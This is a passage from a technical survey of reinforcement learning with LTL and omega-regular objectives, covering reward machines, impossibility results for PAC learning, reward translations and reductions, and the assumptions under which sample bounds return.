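An agent often has a second goal, such as using little energy while it patrols. If this goal is itself an average reward (mean payoff), the agent should maximise it among the policies that satisfy the specification with the highest probability. Kazemi and colleagues show that the best policy may need infinite memory. In their example, the specification is $\mathsf{GF}a$ and the external reward is 1 for each step spent waiting in a state without $a$. If the agent waits for $k$ steps, visits $a$, and repeats this with an ever larger $k$, it visits $a$ infinitely often and still averages 1. With a fixed $k$, it averages $k/(k+2)$, which is 0.99 for $k = 198$.

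Their reward machine approximates this behaviour with one additional bit. While the bit is 0, the agent collects the external reward. At every step the bit changes to 1 with a small probability $\beta$, and then a penalty lowers every reward until the agent takes an accepting transition, which sets the bit back to 0. The agent therefore spends most of its time on the external reward but must occasionally make progress on the specification. Two heavily penalised reset actions, one for the automaton and one for the bit, keep the product communicating.

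For every $\varepsilon > 0$, if $\beta$ is small enough and the reset penalties are large enough, a memoryless optimal policy on this product maximises the satisfaction probability and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best external average. Both thresholds depend on the environment. If $\beta$ then shrinks towards 0 while the agent carries out the learned policy, the external average becomes exactly optimal, but this requires infinite memory. In seven case studies, the learned policies all satisfied the specification with probability 1. Their external averages were within 0.005 of the optimum in six studies and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

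### Why a fixed reward cannot work for all objectives

Le and colleagues allow any omega-regular objective and any finite environment, so they cannot assume that the agent can correct its mistakes. They first show that a reward that depends only on the environment's current transition is not enough. In their example, a car can wait or drive to a petrol station and back, and it should visit the station exactly once. Whatever the rewards are, a car that visits once and then waits forever has the same average reward as a car that always waits. Any reward that makes the first policy optimal therefore also makes always waiting optimal, although it fails the objective.

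Adding the automaton's state to the reward solves this case, but their second example shows that this is not always enough. The specification is $\mathsf{GF}g$. From the initial state, which has no label, the action "leave" leads with probability $p$ to an absorbing state labelled $g$ and otherwise to a dead end. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is with probability $p$ and otherwise takes it briefly through a state labelled $g$ and back.

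- If $p = 1$, "leave" satisfies the specification with probability 1 and "stay" never sees $g$. The reward for a step in the absorbing state must therefore be higher than the reward for staying.
- If $p$ is slightly below 1, "stay" sees $g$ infinitely often with probability 1, while "leave" succeeds only with probability $p$. But the average rewards have hardly changed, so the agent still prefers "leave".

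The automaton's state does not help, because under "stay" it is nearly always the same. A correct reward has to depend on whether the detour exists, which the agent can learn only by taking it.

### A reward machine that remembers transitions

Le and colleagues therefore use a reward machine that records which transitions the agent has seen. The construction is easier to follow if the agent knows which transitions of the product are possible, but not their probabilities. It can then find the accepting end components by a graph search. Giving a reward of 1 for every step inside such a component would remove the dependence on frequency, but it would also reward an agent that goes round a smaller, non-accepting loop within the component.

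To rule this out, Le and colleagues use accepting simple end components, which have exactly one permitted action in each state. An agent that follows these actions keeps visiting every state in the component, including the accepting ones. Every accepting end component contains a simple one. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step in a chosen simple component, but if the agent deviates from the permitted action there, it gives no reward from then on. A run that settles in such a component has an average reward of 1, and every other run has an average of 0. In Environment A, "steady" now correctly averages 1 and "risky" 0.6.

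If the possible transitions are unknown, the reward machine needs more memory. Its state is a triple $(q, f, E)$, where $q$ is the state of a deterministic Rabin automaton, $f$ is a flag that turns reward on or off, and $E$ is the set of product transitions seen so far. The machine computes the simple components as if $E$ contained every possible transition. If the agent deviates from a permitted action through a transition already in $E$, the flag turns reward off. A new transition enlarges $E$ and turns reward on again, which can happen only finitely often.

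The machine may give rewards in a component that turns out not to be closed. In Environment B, it gives a reward of 1 per step in the leaky loop until the agent falls out. At $e = 0.001$ that is about 1,000 rewards, but they don't affect the long-run average, so the average reward is 0 for "leaky" and 0.5 for "coin".

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy $\pi$. The proof that optimal policies are preserved rests on two inequalities:

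- For every policy $\pi$, $J(\pi) \le \mathrm{PSat}(\pi)$. A run with average reward 1 stays forever in a component that looks closed and accepting. It takes the permitted actions infinitely often, so with probability 1 it has seen all their outcomes, and the component really is closed and accepting.
- For every policy $\pi$, there is a policy $\pi'$ with $\mathrm{PSat}(\pi) \le J(\pi')$. It follows $\pi$ until it reaches a true accepting simple component and then takes the permitted actions. Eventually $E$ contains the whole component, and from then on every step pays 1.

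If $\pi$ maximises the average reward, then

$$\mathrm{PSat}(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} \mathrm{PSat}(\pi').$$

The scheme is therefore faithful with no threshold to meet, even for policies with unlimited memory. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability. This answers a question Alur and colleagues left open. It is consistent with their proof that machines which read only labels cannot succeed, because this machine also reads states and actions.

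The drawback is the machine's size. The patrol robot's product has only 24 conceivable transitions, but they form $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, possible sets $E$. A single run passes through at most 25 of these sets, since $E$ only grows. If the possible transitions are known in advance, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

### From discounted problems to the average

The set $E$ never shrinks, so the product with this machine is not communicating, and Differential Q-learning has no guarantee on it. Le and colleagues instead solve a sequence of discounted problems. In stage $k$, their algorithm calls a learner with a PAC guarantee for discounted rewards, with

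$$\gamma_k = 1-\frac1k, \qquad \varepsilon_k = \frac1k, \qquad \delta_k = \frac1{k^2}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta_k$, the learner returns a memoryless policy on the product whose discounted reward is within $\varepsilon_k$ of the optimum.

The proof uses the fact that, for each memoryless policy, the discounted reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$ approaches the average reward as $\gamma$ approaches 1. As in the proof for the sink, there is a positive gap $\Delta$ between the optimal average and the best average that a non-optimal deterministic memoryless policy achieves. The paper's definition also allows randomised memoryless policies, but the argument needs deterministic ones because there are only finitely many of them. From some stage on, the scaled discounted reward of every such policy is within $\Delta/4$ of its average, and $\varepsilon_k$ is at most $\Delta/4$. When the learner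 succeeds at such a stage, the policy it returns falls short of the optimal average by at most $3\Delta/4$. This policy must be optimal, since every non-optimal one falls short by at least $\Delta$.

The learner can still fail in some stages, but the sum of all $1/k^2$ is about 1.64, so the expected number of failures is finite. With probability 1, therefore, the failures stop after some stage, and every policy the algorithm returns from then on is optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues write that Le and colleagues prove only that the values of the policies converge, but the theorem states the stronger result that the policies themselves are eventually all optimal.

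The theorem gives no way to tell when that stage has come. In Environment B with $e = 0.001$, the discounted problems favour "leaky" until $\gamma_k$ reaches about 0.999, which takes roughly 1,000 stages. With a smaller $e$ it takes longer, and the agent does not know $e$.

The method of Le and colleagues requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities, any bound on them, or which transitions are possible. It assumes a finite, fully observable environment and a simulator that the agent can restart, whereas the method of Kazemi and colleagues works in one uninterrupted run.

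Whether the algorithm of Le and colleagues is model-free depends on the learner it calls, which they treat as a black box. They note that many learners with the required guarantee are model-based, and they suggest reusing the estimated probabilities from one stage in the next. A model-free learner with the same guarantee would work equally well, but the reward machine would still store the part of the product graph that the agent has seen, which is more than the fixed number of values per state-action pair that a model-free method may keep. Palasamudram and colleagues correctly describe the approach as theoretical and without an implementation, since Le and colleagues report no experiments.

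## What no learning algorithm can guarantee

The algorithm of Le and colleagues eventually returns only optimal policies, but nobody can say in advance when. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, for most LTL formulas, no algorithm, model-free or model-based, can guarantee a good enough policy after a number of samples fixed in advance.

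### Limit guarantees and PAC guarantees

Let $V^*$ be the best satisfaction probability in an environment, and let $\pi_n$ be the policy that a learner returns after $n$ samples. The learner converges in the limit if, in every environment, $\mathrm{PSat}(\pi_n)$ approaches $V^*$ with probability 1. It is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ and every error probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a number $N$ such that, in every environment,

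$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{PSat}(\pi_N) \ge V^* - \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The number $N$ may depend on the formula, $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, and the numbers of states and actions, because the learner knows these, but not on the transition probabilities. A limit guarantee is weaker because the number of samples needed can differ between environments, with no upper bound that holds for all of them.

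Yang and colleagues also require $N$ to be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. Their 2023 paper on continuous objectives drops this condition to focus on whether any finite $N$ exists, and the impossibility proof does not depend on it either. The proof even covers learners with a generative model, which lets them sample the next state for any state and action without first reaching that state.

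### The hierarchy of LTL formulas

Whether $N$ exists depends on how much of a run it takes to decide the formula. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli classified LTL formulas on this basis in 1987.

| Class | Example | Defining property |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | $a \wedge \mathsf{X}a$ | the first $H$ steps decide the formula, for some fixed $H$ |
| Guarantee | $\mathsf{F}a$ | every satisfying run has a finite beginning that establishes the formula |
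| Safety | $\mathsf{G}a$ | every violating run has a finite beginning that refutes the formula |
| Obligation | $\mathsf{F}a \wedge \mathsf{G}b$ | a logical combination of guarantee and safety formulas |
| Persistence | $\mathsf{FG}a$ | a test on finite beginnings succeeds from some point on |
| Recurrence | $\mathsf{GF}a$ | a test on finite beginnings succeeds infinitely often |
| Reactivity | $\mathsf{GF}a \wedge \mathsf{FG}b$ | a logical combination of recurrence and persistence formulas |

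The finitary formulas are exactly those that belong to both the guarantee class and the safety class. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in all environments if and only if it is finitary. For the patrol robot, "stay out of the stairwell for the first 1,000 steps" is therefore PAC-learnable in all environments, but "never enter the stairwell" is not.

The positive half of the theorem relies on existing PAC algorithms for rewards over a fixed number of steps. A finitary formula has a finite automaton that reaches a verdict within $H$ steps. If the agent receives a reward of 1 when the verdict is "satisfied", its expected total reward over $H$ steps equals the satisfaction probability, so these algorithms apply. The guarantee can still require many samples. Yang and colleagues' sample bound contains the terms $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ and $H^4/\varepsilon$, and it also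 grows with the size of the automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

At about the same time, Alur and colleagues independently proved the weaker result that no PAC algorithm works for every safety specification. Their proof gives one specification that no algorithm can PAC-learn, so it leaves open whether others are learnable. They also conclude that average reward has no PAC algorithm, because it can express safety. Translating a specification to average reward therefore cannot provide the missing sample bound.

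### Two mirrored environments

The proof of the theorem's negative half uses two environments that look the same until a rare event occurs. Each has a starting state $g$ and two absorbing states, $h$ and $q$, and the specification is $\mathsf{F}h$. In the first environment, action $a_1$ leads from $g$ to $h$ with probability $p$, and action $a_2$ leads from $g$ to $q$ with probability $p$. The second environment swaps these destinations. In both, the agent otherwise stays in $g$. An agent that always takes the action that leads to $h$ reaches $h$ with probability 1, however small $p$ is, because it can keep trying.

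Only a transition out of $g$ tells the learner which environment it is in. In $N$ samples, it sees such a transition with probability at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million and $N$ is 10,000, this is just under 1%. The proof turns this observation into a bound in four steps:

- For every policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. The agent leaves $g$ with probability $p$ at each step, whatever it does, and a move that takes it to $h$ in one environment takes it to $q$ in the other.
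- The best satisfaction probability is 1 in both environments. If $\varepsilon < 1/2$, no policy can therefore be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in both.
- As long as no sample leaves $g$, the learner's data have the same distribution in both environments, and so does the policy it returns. In at least one environment, that policy is nearly optimal with probability at most 1/2.
- In that environment, the learner fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most $\delta$.

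For $\delta < 1/2$, it follows that

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $\delta = 0.1$, the learner needs at least 1.6 million samples. With 10,000 samples, its chance of success in the less favourable environment is at most 50.5%. The lower bound on the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$, and $p$ can be arbitrarily small. Any $N$ chosen in advance, polynomial or not, is therefore too small for some $p$.

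The difficulty arises because success after a million steps counts as much under $\mathsf{F}h$ as success after ten. If the specification were "reach $h$ within 10,000 steps", every policy would have a satisfaction probability below 1% in both environments, and so would be within 0.01 of the optimum without any learning. A user whose robot will run for only 10,000 steps therefore loses little by choosing the wrong action here, although that choice is a complete failure by the theorem's standard.

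### From one formula to all non-finitary formulas

The same pair of environments also defeats the safety formula $\mathsf{G}\neg q$, because the agent avoids $q$ forever only by reaching $h$ (apart from runs of probability 0 that never leave $g$). For other formulas, Yang and colleagues keep the structure and change the labels. They use what they call uncommittable words. An accepted word $x\,y^{\omega}$, which consists of a beginning $x$ and a pattern $y$ repeated forever, is uncommittable if there are finite words $z$ and $t$ such that the formula rejects

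$$x\,y^{i}\,z\,t^{\omega} \quad\text{for every } i .$$

A change can still ruin the run no matter how long the good pattern has lasted. For $\mathsf{GF}g$, the pattern $y$ can be a single step with $g$, and $z$ and $t$ can each be a single step without it. Similarly, a rejected word is uncommittable if a change can still rescue the run after any number of repetitions. For $\mathsf{F}h$, the word in which $h$ never holds is uncommittable.

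For an accepted uncommittable word, the construction replaces the state $g$ with a chain of states whose labels spell $x$ and then repeat $y$. At the end of each repetition the agent chooses between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and with probability $p$ it leaves the chain. The labels on the $h$ side keep repeating $y$ forever, while those on the $q$ side spell $z$ and then repeat $t$ forever. A run satisfies the formula if and only if it reaches the $h$ side, so the same bound on $N$ holds. For a rejected uncommittable word, the two sides swap labels.

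It remains to prove that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. Yang and colleagues take a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula and look for an accepting cycle that can be reached from the initial state and has a path to a rejecting cycle. The labels on the path to the accepting cycle, around that cycle, on the path to the rejecting cycle and around the rejecting cycle give the words $x$, $y$, $z$ and $t$. If no such accepting cycle exists, a run that reaches an accepting cycle can no longer fail, so a finite prefix is enough to establish the formula, which therefore belongs to the guarantee class. Likewise, a formula without an uncommittable rejected word belongs to the safety class. A non-finitary formula is outside at least one of these classes, so it has an uncommittable accepted or rejected word.

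This argument uses only the automaton, so it also applies to omega-regular objectives that LTL cannot express. One example is "$p$ holds at every even moment", which a single violation refutes but no finite run can establish.

### The effect on existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues also measured how existing algorithms depend on $p$. They tested 15 methods, combining five reward schemes from the Mungojerrie software, including the sink and the scheme with two discount factors, with Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA. In the mirrored environment, they varied $p$ in five steps from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples in 21 steps from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training until they had a precise estimate of the probability that the learned policy was within 0.1 of the optimum.

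For each $p$, this probability rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increased, and it rose later for smaller $p$. Yang and colleagues describe the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially as $p$ decreases. Growth in proportion to $1/p$, as in the lower bound, would fit this description, because $p$ shrinks by a constant factor from one setting to the next. Under that bound, a 90% guarantee requires at least 16 samples at $p = 0.1$ and 1,609 at $p = 0.001$.

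A second test led to the same conclusion. It used the formula $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$ in a grid adapted from Sadigh and colleagues, with traps and a high probability that a move leaves the agent in place. Poor settings are unlikely to explain the delays, because Yang and colleagues had tuned them so that all methods could succeed within 100,000 steps in the first environment. The experiments show that these 15 methods depend on $p$, and the proof shows that every other method must too.

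### Translations that leave the environment unchanged

Alur and colleagues ask instead whether a translation into rewards can be correct without depending on the transition probabilities. Such a translation could be correct even if no learner could solve the resulting reward problem within a known number of samples.

Their simplest translation, called a specification translation, takes the states, actions, initial state, labels and specification, and returns rewards for the same environment. It is optimality-preserving if, for all transition probabilities, every reward-optimal policy is also optimal for the specification. This is faithfulness with the added requirement that the same rewards work whatever the probabilities are.

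No such translation to discounted reward exists, even for $\mathsf{F}b$. In the counterexample, the agent chooses between "gamble", which leads to a goal labelled $b$ with probability $r$ and otherwise to a dead end, and "wait", which leads to a room that the agent leaves for the goal with probability $e$ at each step. If $r = 1$ and $e = 0$, only "gamble" reaches the goal, so a correct translation must give it a higher discounted reward by some margin. If $e is instead tiny but positive, a waiting agent almost always sees what it would see at $e = 0$ until discounting has made later rewards negligible, so its expected reward hardly changes. "Gamble" therefore still has the higher reward if $r$ is slightly below 1, but "wait" now reaches the goal with probability 1 and "gamble" only with probability $r$.

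For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $r = 0.9$ and $e = 0.001$. "Gamble" is then worth 0.9 and "wait" only 0.09. More elaborate rewards do not help, because the proof allows rewards to depend on the whole history, and with small changes it also works for safety specifications.

Average reward does better. For $\mathsf{F}b$, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the first $b$, and for a safety specification it can give 1 at every step until the first violation. In both cases the average reward equals the probability of satisfying the specification. These machines read only labels, so they work in any environment.

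For $\mathsf{GF}b$, no finite machine that reads only labels can work. Such a machine ends up in a cycle if $b$ always holds, and also if $b$ never holds. The cycles for "always $b$" must have a higher average reward than those for "never $b$", or the agent would choose wrongly between the two. There are only finitely many cycles, so some fixed margin separates them. If $b$ holds only once in every $m$ steps, the specification is still satisfied, but for large $m$ the average reward is close to that of a run without any $b$. An agent that maximises the average reward will therefore prefer, over such a run, a gamble that usually leads to constant $b$ but sometimes to a dead end.

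Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could succeed, as the machine of Le and colleagues does. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* cites Alur and colleagues for the "well known" result that LTL has no translation to discounted reward. The statement is correct under the paper's definition of a translation, which leaves the environment unchanged. Read alone, however, it could seem to cover schemes that alter the environment, such as the sink, for which Alur and colleagues prove less.

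### Reductions that alter the environment

To cover such schemes, Alur and colleagues define a step-wise sampling-based reduction. It builds a new environment that the learner can simulate using the simulator for the old one. Each new state contains an old state along with anything the reduction adds. Each step either changes only the added part or takes one step in the old environment, under rules that do not depend on the unknown probabilities. The reduction also includes a rule that converts each policy for the new environment into one for the old. The product with an automaton and the sink with a fixed $\zeta$ are both reductions of this kind.

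Their theorem about these reductions uses two notions of robustness. A specification is robust if a policy that is optimal for slightly wrong transition probabilities is nearly optimal for the true ones. Discounted reward has this property, but safety and many other LTL specifications do not. For example, in Environment B, "leaky" is optimal at $e = 0$, but "coin" is optimal for every positive $e$, however small.

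A reduction is robust if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an $\varepsilon' > 0$ such that every policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon'$ of the best has a satisfaction probability within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Alur and colleagues prove that there is no robust step-wise reduction from safety specifications to discounted reward, or to any other robust specification that always has an optimal policy.

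This theorem does not exclude a reduction that is exact but not robust, meaning that optimal policies correspond but nearly optimal ones may not. Alur and colleagues listed as open whether an exact reduction exists from LTL to either discounted or average reward. The machine of Le and colleagues provides one for average reward. It translates the specification without changing the environment, which is a special case of a reduction, and the translation is also robust.

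For discounted reward, a short argument with Environment B shows that no exact reduction exists, although Alur and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Such a reduction would have to fix the new states, the rewards and the discount factor without knowing $e$. For each $e$, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal in the new environment. There are only finitely many such policies, so one of them must be optimal for infinitely many positive values of $e$ that approach 0. Every policy's discounted reward changes continuously with $e$, so this policy is also optimal at $e = 0$. Converted back to Environment B, the same policy would have to choose "coin" for those positive values of $e$ and "leaky" at $e = 0$, which is impossible.

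The argument also covers schemes with several discount factors below 1, because Alur and colleagues show how to reduce them to a single factor. The argument fails for average reward, which can jump when $e$ reaches 0.

| Environment | Reward | Result for LTL specifications |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | discounted, with any dependence on history | impossible, even for reachability and safety |
| unchanged | average, from a machine that reads only labels | possible for reachability and safety, impossible for $\mathsf{GF}b$ |
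| unchanged | average, from a machine that also reads states and actions | possible |
| altered, at most one old step per new step | discounted | Alur and colleagues exclude robust reductions; the argument above excludes exact ones |
| altered, no limit on old steps per new step | discounted | left open by Alur and colleagues for robust reductions |

The last row remains difficult because a new step that consists of arbitrarily many old ones can turn a tiny change in the probabilities into a large one. Alur and colleagues point out that even if such a reduction exists, it could be hard to simulate, since a single step might take arbitrarily long.

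### Why limit guarantees and the sink survive

The impossibility of PAC learning depends on assuming that the transition probabilities can be arbitrarily small and that the learner must fix the number of samples in advance. If the learner knows that $p$ is at least 0.01 in the mirrored environments, 230 samples are enough to see an informative transition with probability 90%. The next section covers PAC algorithms that rely on this kind of knowledge.

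Without such knowledge, the learner can still converge in the limit. In the mirrored environments, a learner that keeps sampling in $g$ will see an informative transition with probability 1, after $1/p$ samples on average, and can choose correctly from then on. This average is finite for each environment but has no upper bound across all of them. Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out only a bound that holds across all environments, so it is consistent with Le and colleagues' convergence result.

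The sink translation is also consistent with the results on reductions, because the threshold for $\zeta$ depends on the environment. Alur and colleagues therefore describe the translation as a family of reductions, one for each $\zeta$.

Fixing $\zeta$ does not make the problem PAC-learnable either. In the mirrored environments, the probability of reaching the sink equals the probability of reaching $h$ for every policy and every $\zeta$. The translation is therefore exact, and the lower bound on $N$ applies to it unchanged. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' 2021 conjecture that objectives of this type become PAC-learnable once their parameters are fixed. In 2023, Yang and colleagues wrote that their proof strategy for the scheme with two discount factors also applies to the sink, but this holds only if the learner also discounts by a fixed $\gamma < 1$.

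With that discount, however, the guarantee may be of very little use. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, no policy in the mirrored environments has a discounted sink reward above 0.0001. A learner that always returns the wrong action is therefore within 0.0001 of the best discounted reward, yet it satisfies the specification with probability 0.

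## Which assumptions bring guarantees back

The impossibility results no longer apply if the learner knows something that bounds how rare the decisive transitions are or how long a run takes to settle. Without such knowledge, it can still aim for convergence in the limit. Researchers have proved both kinds of guarantee, but nearly all for model-based algorithms.

### A known graph or a known minimum probability

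In 2014, Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu published a PAC algorithm for LTL that learns from sampled runs. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, point out that this algorithm requires the transition graph, i.e. knowledge of which transitions have non-zero probability. With the graph, the learner can find the accepting end components before sampling any runs, and then only has to estimate the probabilities of reaching them.

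The graph alone does not determine how many samples are enough. Suppose that in the mirrored environments of the last section each action can lead to both absorbing states. In the first environment, $a_1$ leads from $g$ to $h$ with probability $0.9p$ and to $q$ with probability $0.1p$, and $a_2$ has these two probabilities swapped. The second environment swaps the two actions. Both environments have the same graph. For $\mathsf{F}h$, the right action has satisfaction probability 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. The learner gets no information about which environment it is in until it sees a transition out of $g$, so the number of samples again grows in proportion to $1/p$. A learner that knows the graph therefore also needs a quantity that bounds this wait.

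Knowing the minimum transition probability $p_{\min}$, or any positive lower bound on it, is enough by itself to restore guarantees. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues used it in 2014 for a PAC algorithm for reachability and described an extension to LTL. In 2019, Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger used it for an algorithm that gives valid bounds on the reachability probability whenever the user stops it. Perez and colleagues expect this method to extend to LTL in the same way.

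Knowing $p_{\min}$ lets the learner recover the graph. If it tries an action $n$ times in a state, it misses a particular possible transition with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. To keep this below $\delta_C$, it needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta_C}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}.$$

For the patrol robot, $p_{\min}$ is 0.1, and 66 tries are enough for $\delta_C = 0.001$. If the probability of a slip on the stairs can be as low as one in a million, the learner needs 6.9 million tries for the same $\delta_C$.

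The learner must also estimate the probabilities themselves. In the version that Palasamudram and colleagues adopt from Ashok and his co-authors, it uses deliberately low estimates. If $n$ tries of an action have led to a particular next state $m$ times, the learner sets the probability of that transition to $m/n - c$, or to 0 if this is negative. The margin is

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_P)}{2n}},$$

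where $\delta_P$ is the permitted probability of error. The estimates for one action add up to less than 1. The learner computes a lower bound on the value by treating the missing probability as certain failure, and an upper bound by treating it as certain success.

Environment B offered a choice between "coin", which succeeds with probability 0.5, and "leaky", a loop that the agent leaves for a dead end with probability $e$ at every step. Suppose the learner has tried "coin" 1,000 times, with 500 successes, and $\delta_P = 0.001$. Then $c$ is 0.062, the estimated probability of each outcome is 0.438, and the value lies between 0.438 and 0.562. The learner can stop once the two bounds are close enough. As when the probabilities are known, the learner must first merge each maximal end component, because otherwise the upper bound for a dead end stays at 1.

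The number of samples that the proof requires is enormous. If a run needs up to $r$ steps before the rest hardly matters, each relevant transition needs about

$$\frac{32\,\ln(2/\delta_P)\,r^2}{\varepsilon^2\,p_{\min}^{2r}}$$

samples. For $r = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\delta_P = 0.001$ this is more than $10^{26}$. The exponent arises because the proof lets the estimation error grow by a factor of $1/p_{\min}$ at each step.

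Much better bounds exist for a learner with a generative model, which can sample any state-action pair directly. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, express them with the transient time $B$. This is the expected time until the run enters a state that it will keep revisiting, for the worst starting state and the worst deterministic memoryless policy. In Environment B with $e = 0.001$, $B$ is about 1,000 because of "leaky". Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Voloshin and colleagues proved in 2022 that

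$$\frac{1}{p_{\min}} + \frac{|S|^2 B}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples per state-action pair are enough for a recurrence objective. Wagner and colleagues reduced this to $1/p + B/\varepsilon^2$, where $p$ bounds only some of the transition probabilities, and proved that no algorithm can do substantially better. For Environment B with four states and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the first expression is about 2.6 billion and the second about 400,000.

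### The recurrence time

Perez and colleagues replace $p_{\min}$ with the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time, which measures how soon a run shows its long-term behaviour. For a fixed policy, it is the smallest $T$ such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of length $T$ visits every state of some bottom strongly connected component (BSCC) twice. Once a run has done this, the transitions it has taken show where it has settled. For an MDP, the recurrence time is the largest such $T$ over all deterministic memoryless policies.

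In Environment B, "coin" leads to an absorbing state in one step and revisits it in the next, so its recurrence time is 2. Under "leaky", the run settles only when it falls into the dead end. For $e = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this takes up to

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

steps, and this is the recurrence time of the whole environment. The quantity depends on the slowest policy, even if nobody would ever choose it.

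If the learner knows $p_{\min}$ but not $T$, it can use the bound

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\!\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

With four states and $p_{\min} = 0.001$, this gives about 30 trillion steps instead of 3,000. A direct estimate of $T$ can therefore be much more useful than $p_{\min}$, if the user can obtain one.

With $T$, evaluating a single policy is easy and needs no permanent model. The learner samples $C$ runs of length $T$. For each run, it draws the graph of the observed transitions and checks whether the component where the run has settled is accepting. The fraction of accepted runs is within $2\varepsilon$ of the satisfaction probability, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

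$$C \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, 738 runs are enough. One of the two $\varepsilon$'s covers runs that had not settled by step $T$, and the other covers sampling error. Comparing all deterministic memoryless policies this way is impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

Perez and colleagues therefore use a model-based algorithm for the search, which they call $\omega$-PAC. The learner treats a state-action pair as known once it has sampled the pair $k$ times. For known pairs, it uses the observed frequencies. It assumes that every unknown pair leads to certain success, and then repeats three steps:

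- compute an optimal policy for this optimistic model;
- follow the policy for $T$ steps from the initial state;
- update the counts.

Optimism drives the exploration. In Environment B, both actions start with a value of 1 in the learner's model. Once "coin" is known, its value drops to about 0.5, so the learner turns to "leaky" until it has seen enough leaks to give that action a value of 0. The learner stops when its current policy can reach only known pairs within $T$ steps.

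The threshold $k$ must be large enough to estimate each probability to within $\varepsilon/(|S|T)$, so that the errors over $T$ steps and $|S|$ successors add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The final policy is then within $6\varepsilon$ of the optimum with high probability. According to Wagner and colleagues, the total number of samples is at most about $|S|^3|A|T^3/\varepsilon^4$, again without constants and logarithmic factors, so doubling the recurrence time multiplies the bound by eight. For Environment B, the expression gives more than $10^{17}$, but this bound, unlike the ones above, does not assume a generative model. The algorithm needs neither the graph nor $p_{\min}$. It also works with Rabin automata, because it never translates the acceptance condition into rewards.

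### The expected conditional distance

For reachability, knowledge about good policies alone is enough. Jakub Svoboda, Suguman Bansal and Krishnendu Chatterjee proposed the expected conditional distance in 2024. It is the average number of steps to the target over only the runs that reach it. For "coin" in Environment B, with the absorbing state labelled $g$ as the target, this distance is 1 for every value of $e$. In the mirrored environments it is $1/p$, so no single bound holds for all of them.

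A short argument explains why such a bound is enough. Suppose that some optimal policy reaches the target with probability $V^*$ and has an expected conditional distance of at most $L$. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $L/H$ of its successful runs take more than $H$ steps, so

$$\Pr(\text{target within } H \text{ steps}) \;\ge\; V^*\Big(1-\frac{L}{H}\Big) \;\ge\; V^*-\varepsilon \qquad\text{if } H = \frac{L}{\varepsilon}.$$

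The learner can therefore solve "reach the target within $H$ steps" instead, which is finitary and PAC-learnable. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for this problem is within $2\varepsilon$ of optimal for the original one. With $L = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a horizon of 200 steps is enough. The number of samples depends on $L$ but not on $p_{\min}$, so a one-in-a-million accident does no harm unless it affects the result.

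### Reachability is only part of the problem

Several of these results concern reachability. Two recent papers, one by Palasamudram and colleagues and the other by Chang and Bansal (*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, 2026), claim that an algorithm with a limit guarantee for reachability immediately yields one for all omega-regular objectives. Both rely on the fact that the target, the set of product states from which the agent can win with probability 1, depends only on the graph.

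The claim is correct for a learner that knows the graph, but without the graph the learner does not know its target. Suppose it must choose between two rooms, with the specification $\mathsf{GF}g$. In the first room, $g$ holds with probability $p$ at each step, and in the second it never holds. The first room satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, but the learner needs about $1/p$ samples to tell them apart.

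Yet every run here enters its final component after one step, so the transient time $B$ is 1. With a known target, such a small $B$ would make the problem easy. Wagner and colleagues find the same difference in the generative-model setting. Reachability needs about $B/\varepsilon^2$ samples per state-action pair, while recurrence needs an additional $1/p$, which they prove is unavoidable.

Alur and colleagues' definition of a reduction also excludes this step, because it requires that the states of the new environment and specification not depend on the transition probabilities, and the target set depends on which of those probabilities are zero. The sink translation does not need the graph, but in general it needs a $\zeta$ above its unknown threshold. An algorithm for reachability therefore extends to omega-regular objectives only if it can also learn the graph or find a suitable $\zeta$.

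### Low regret

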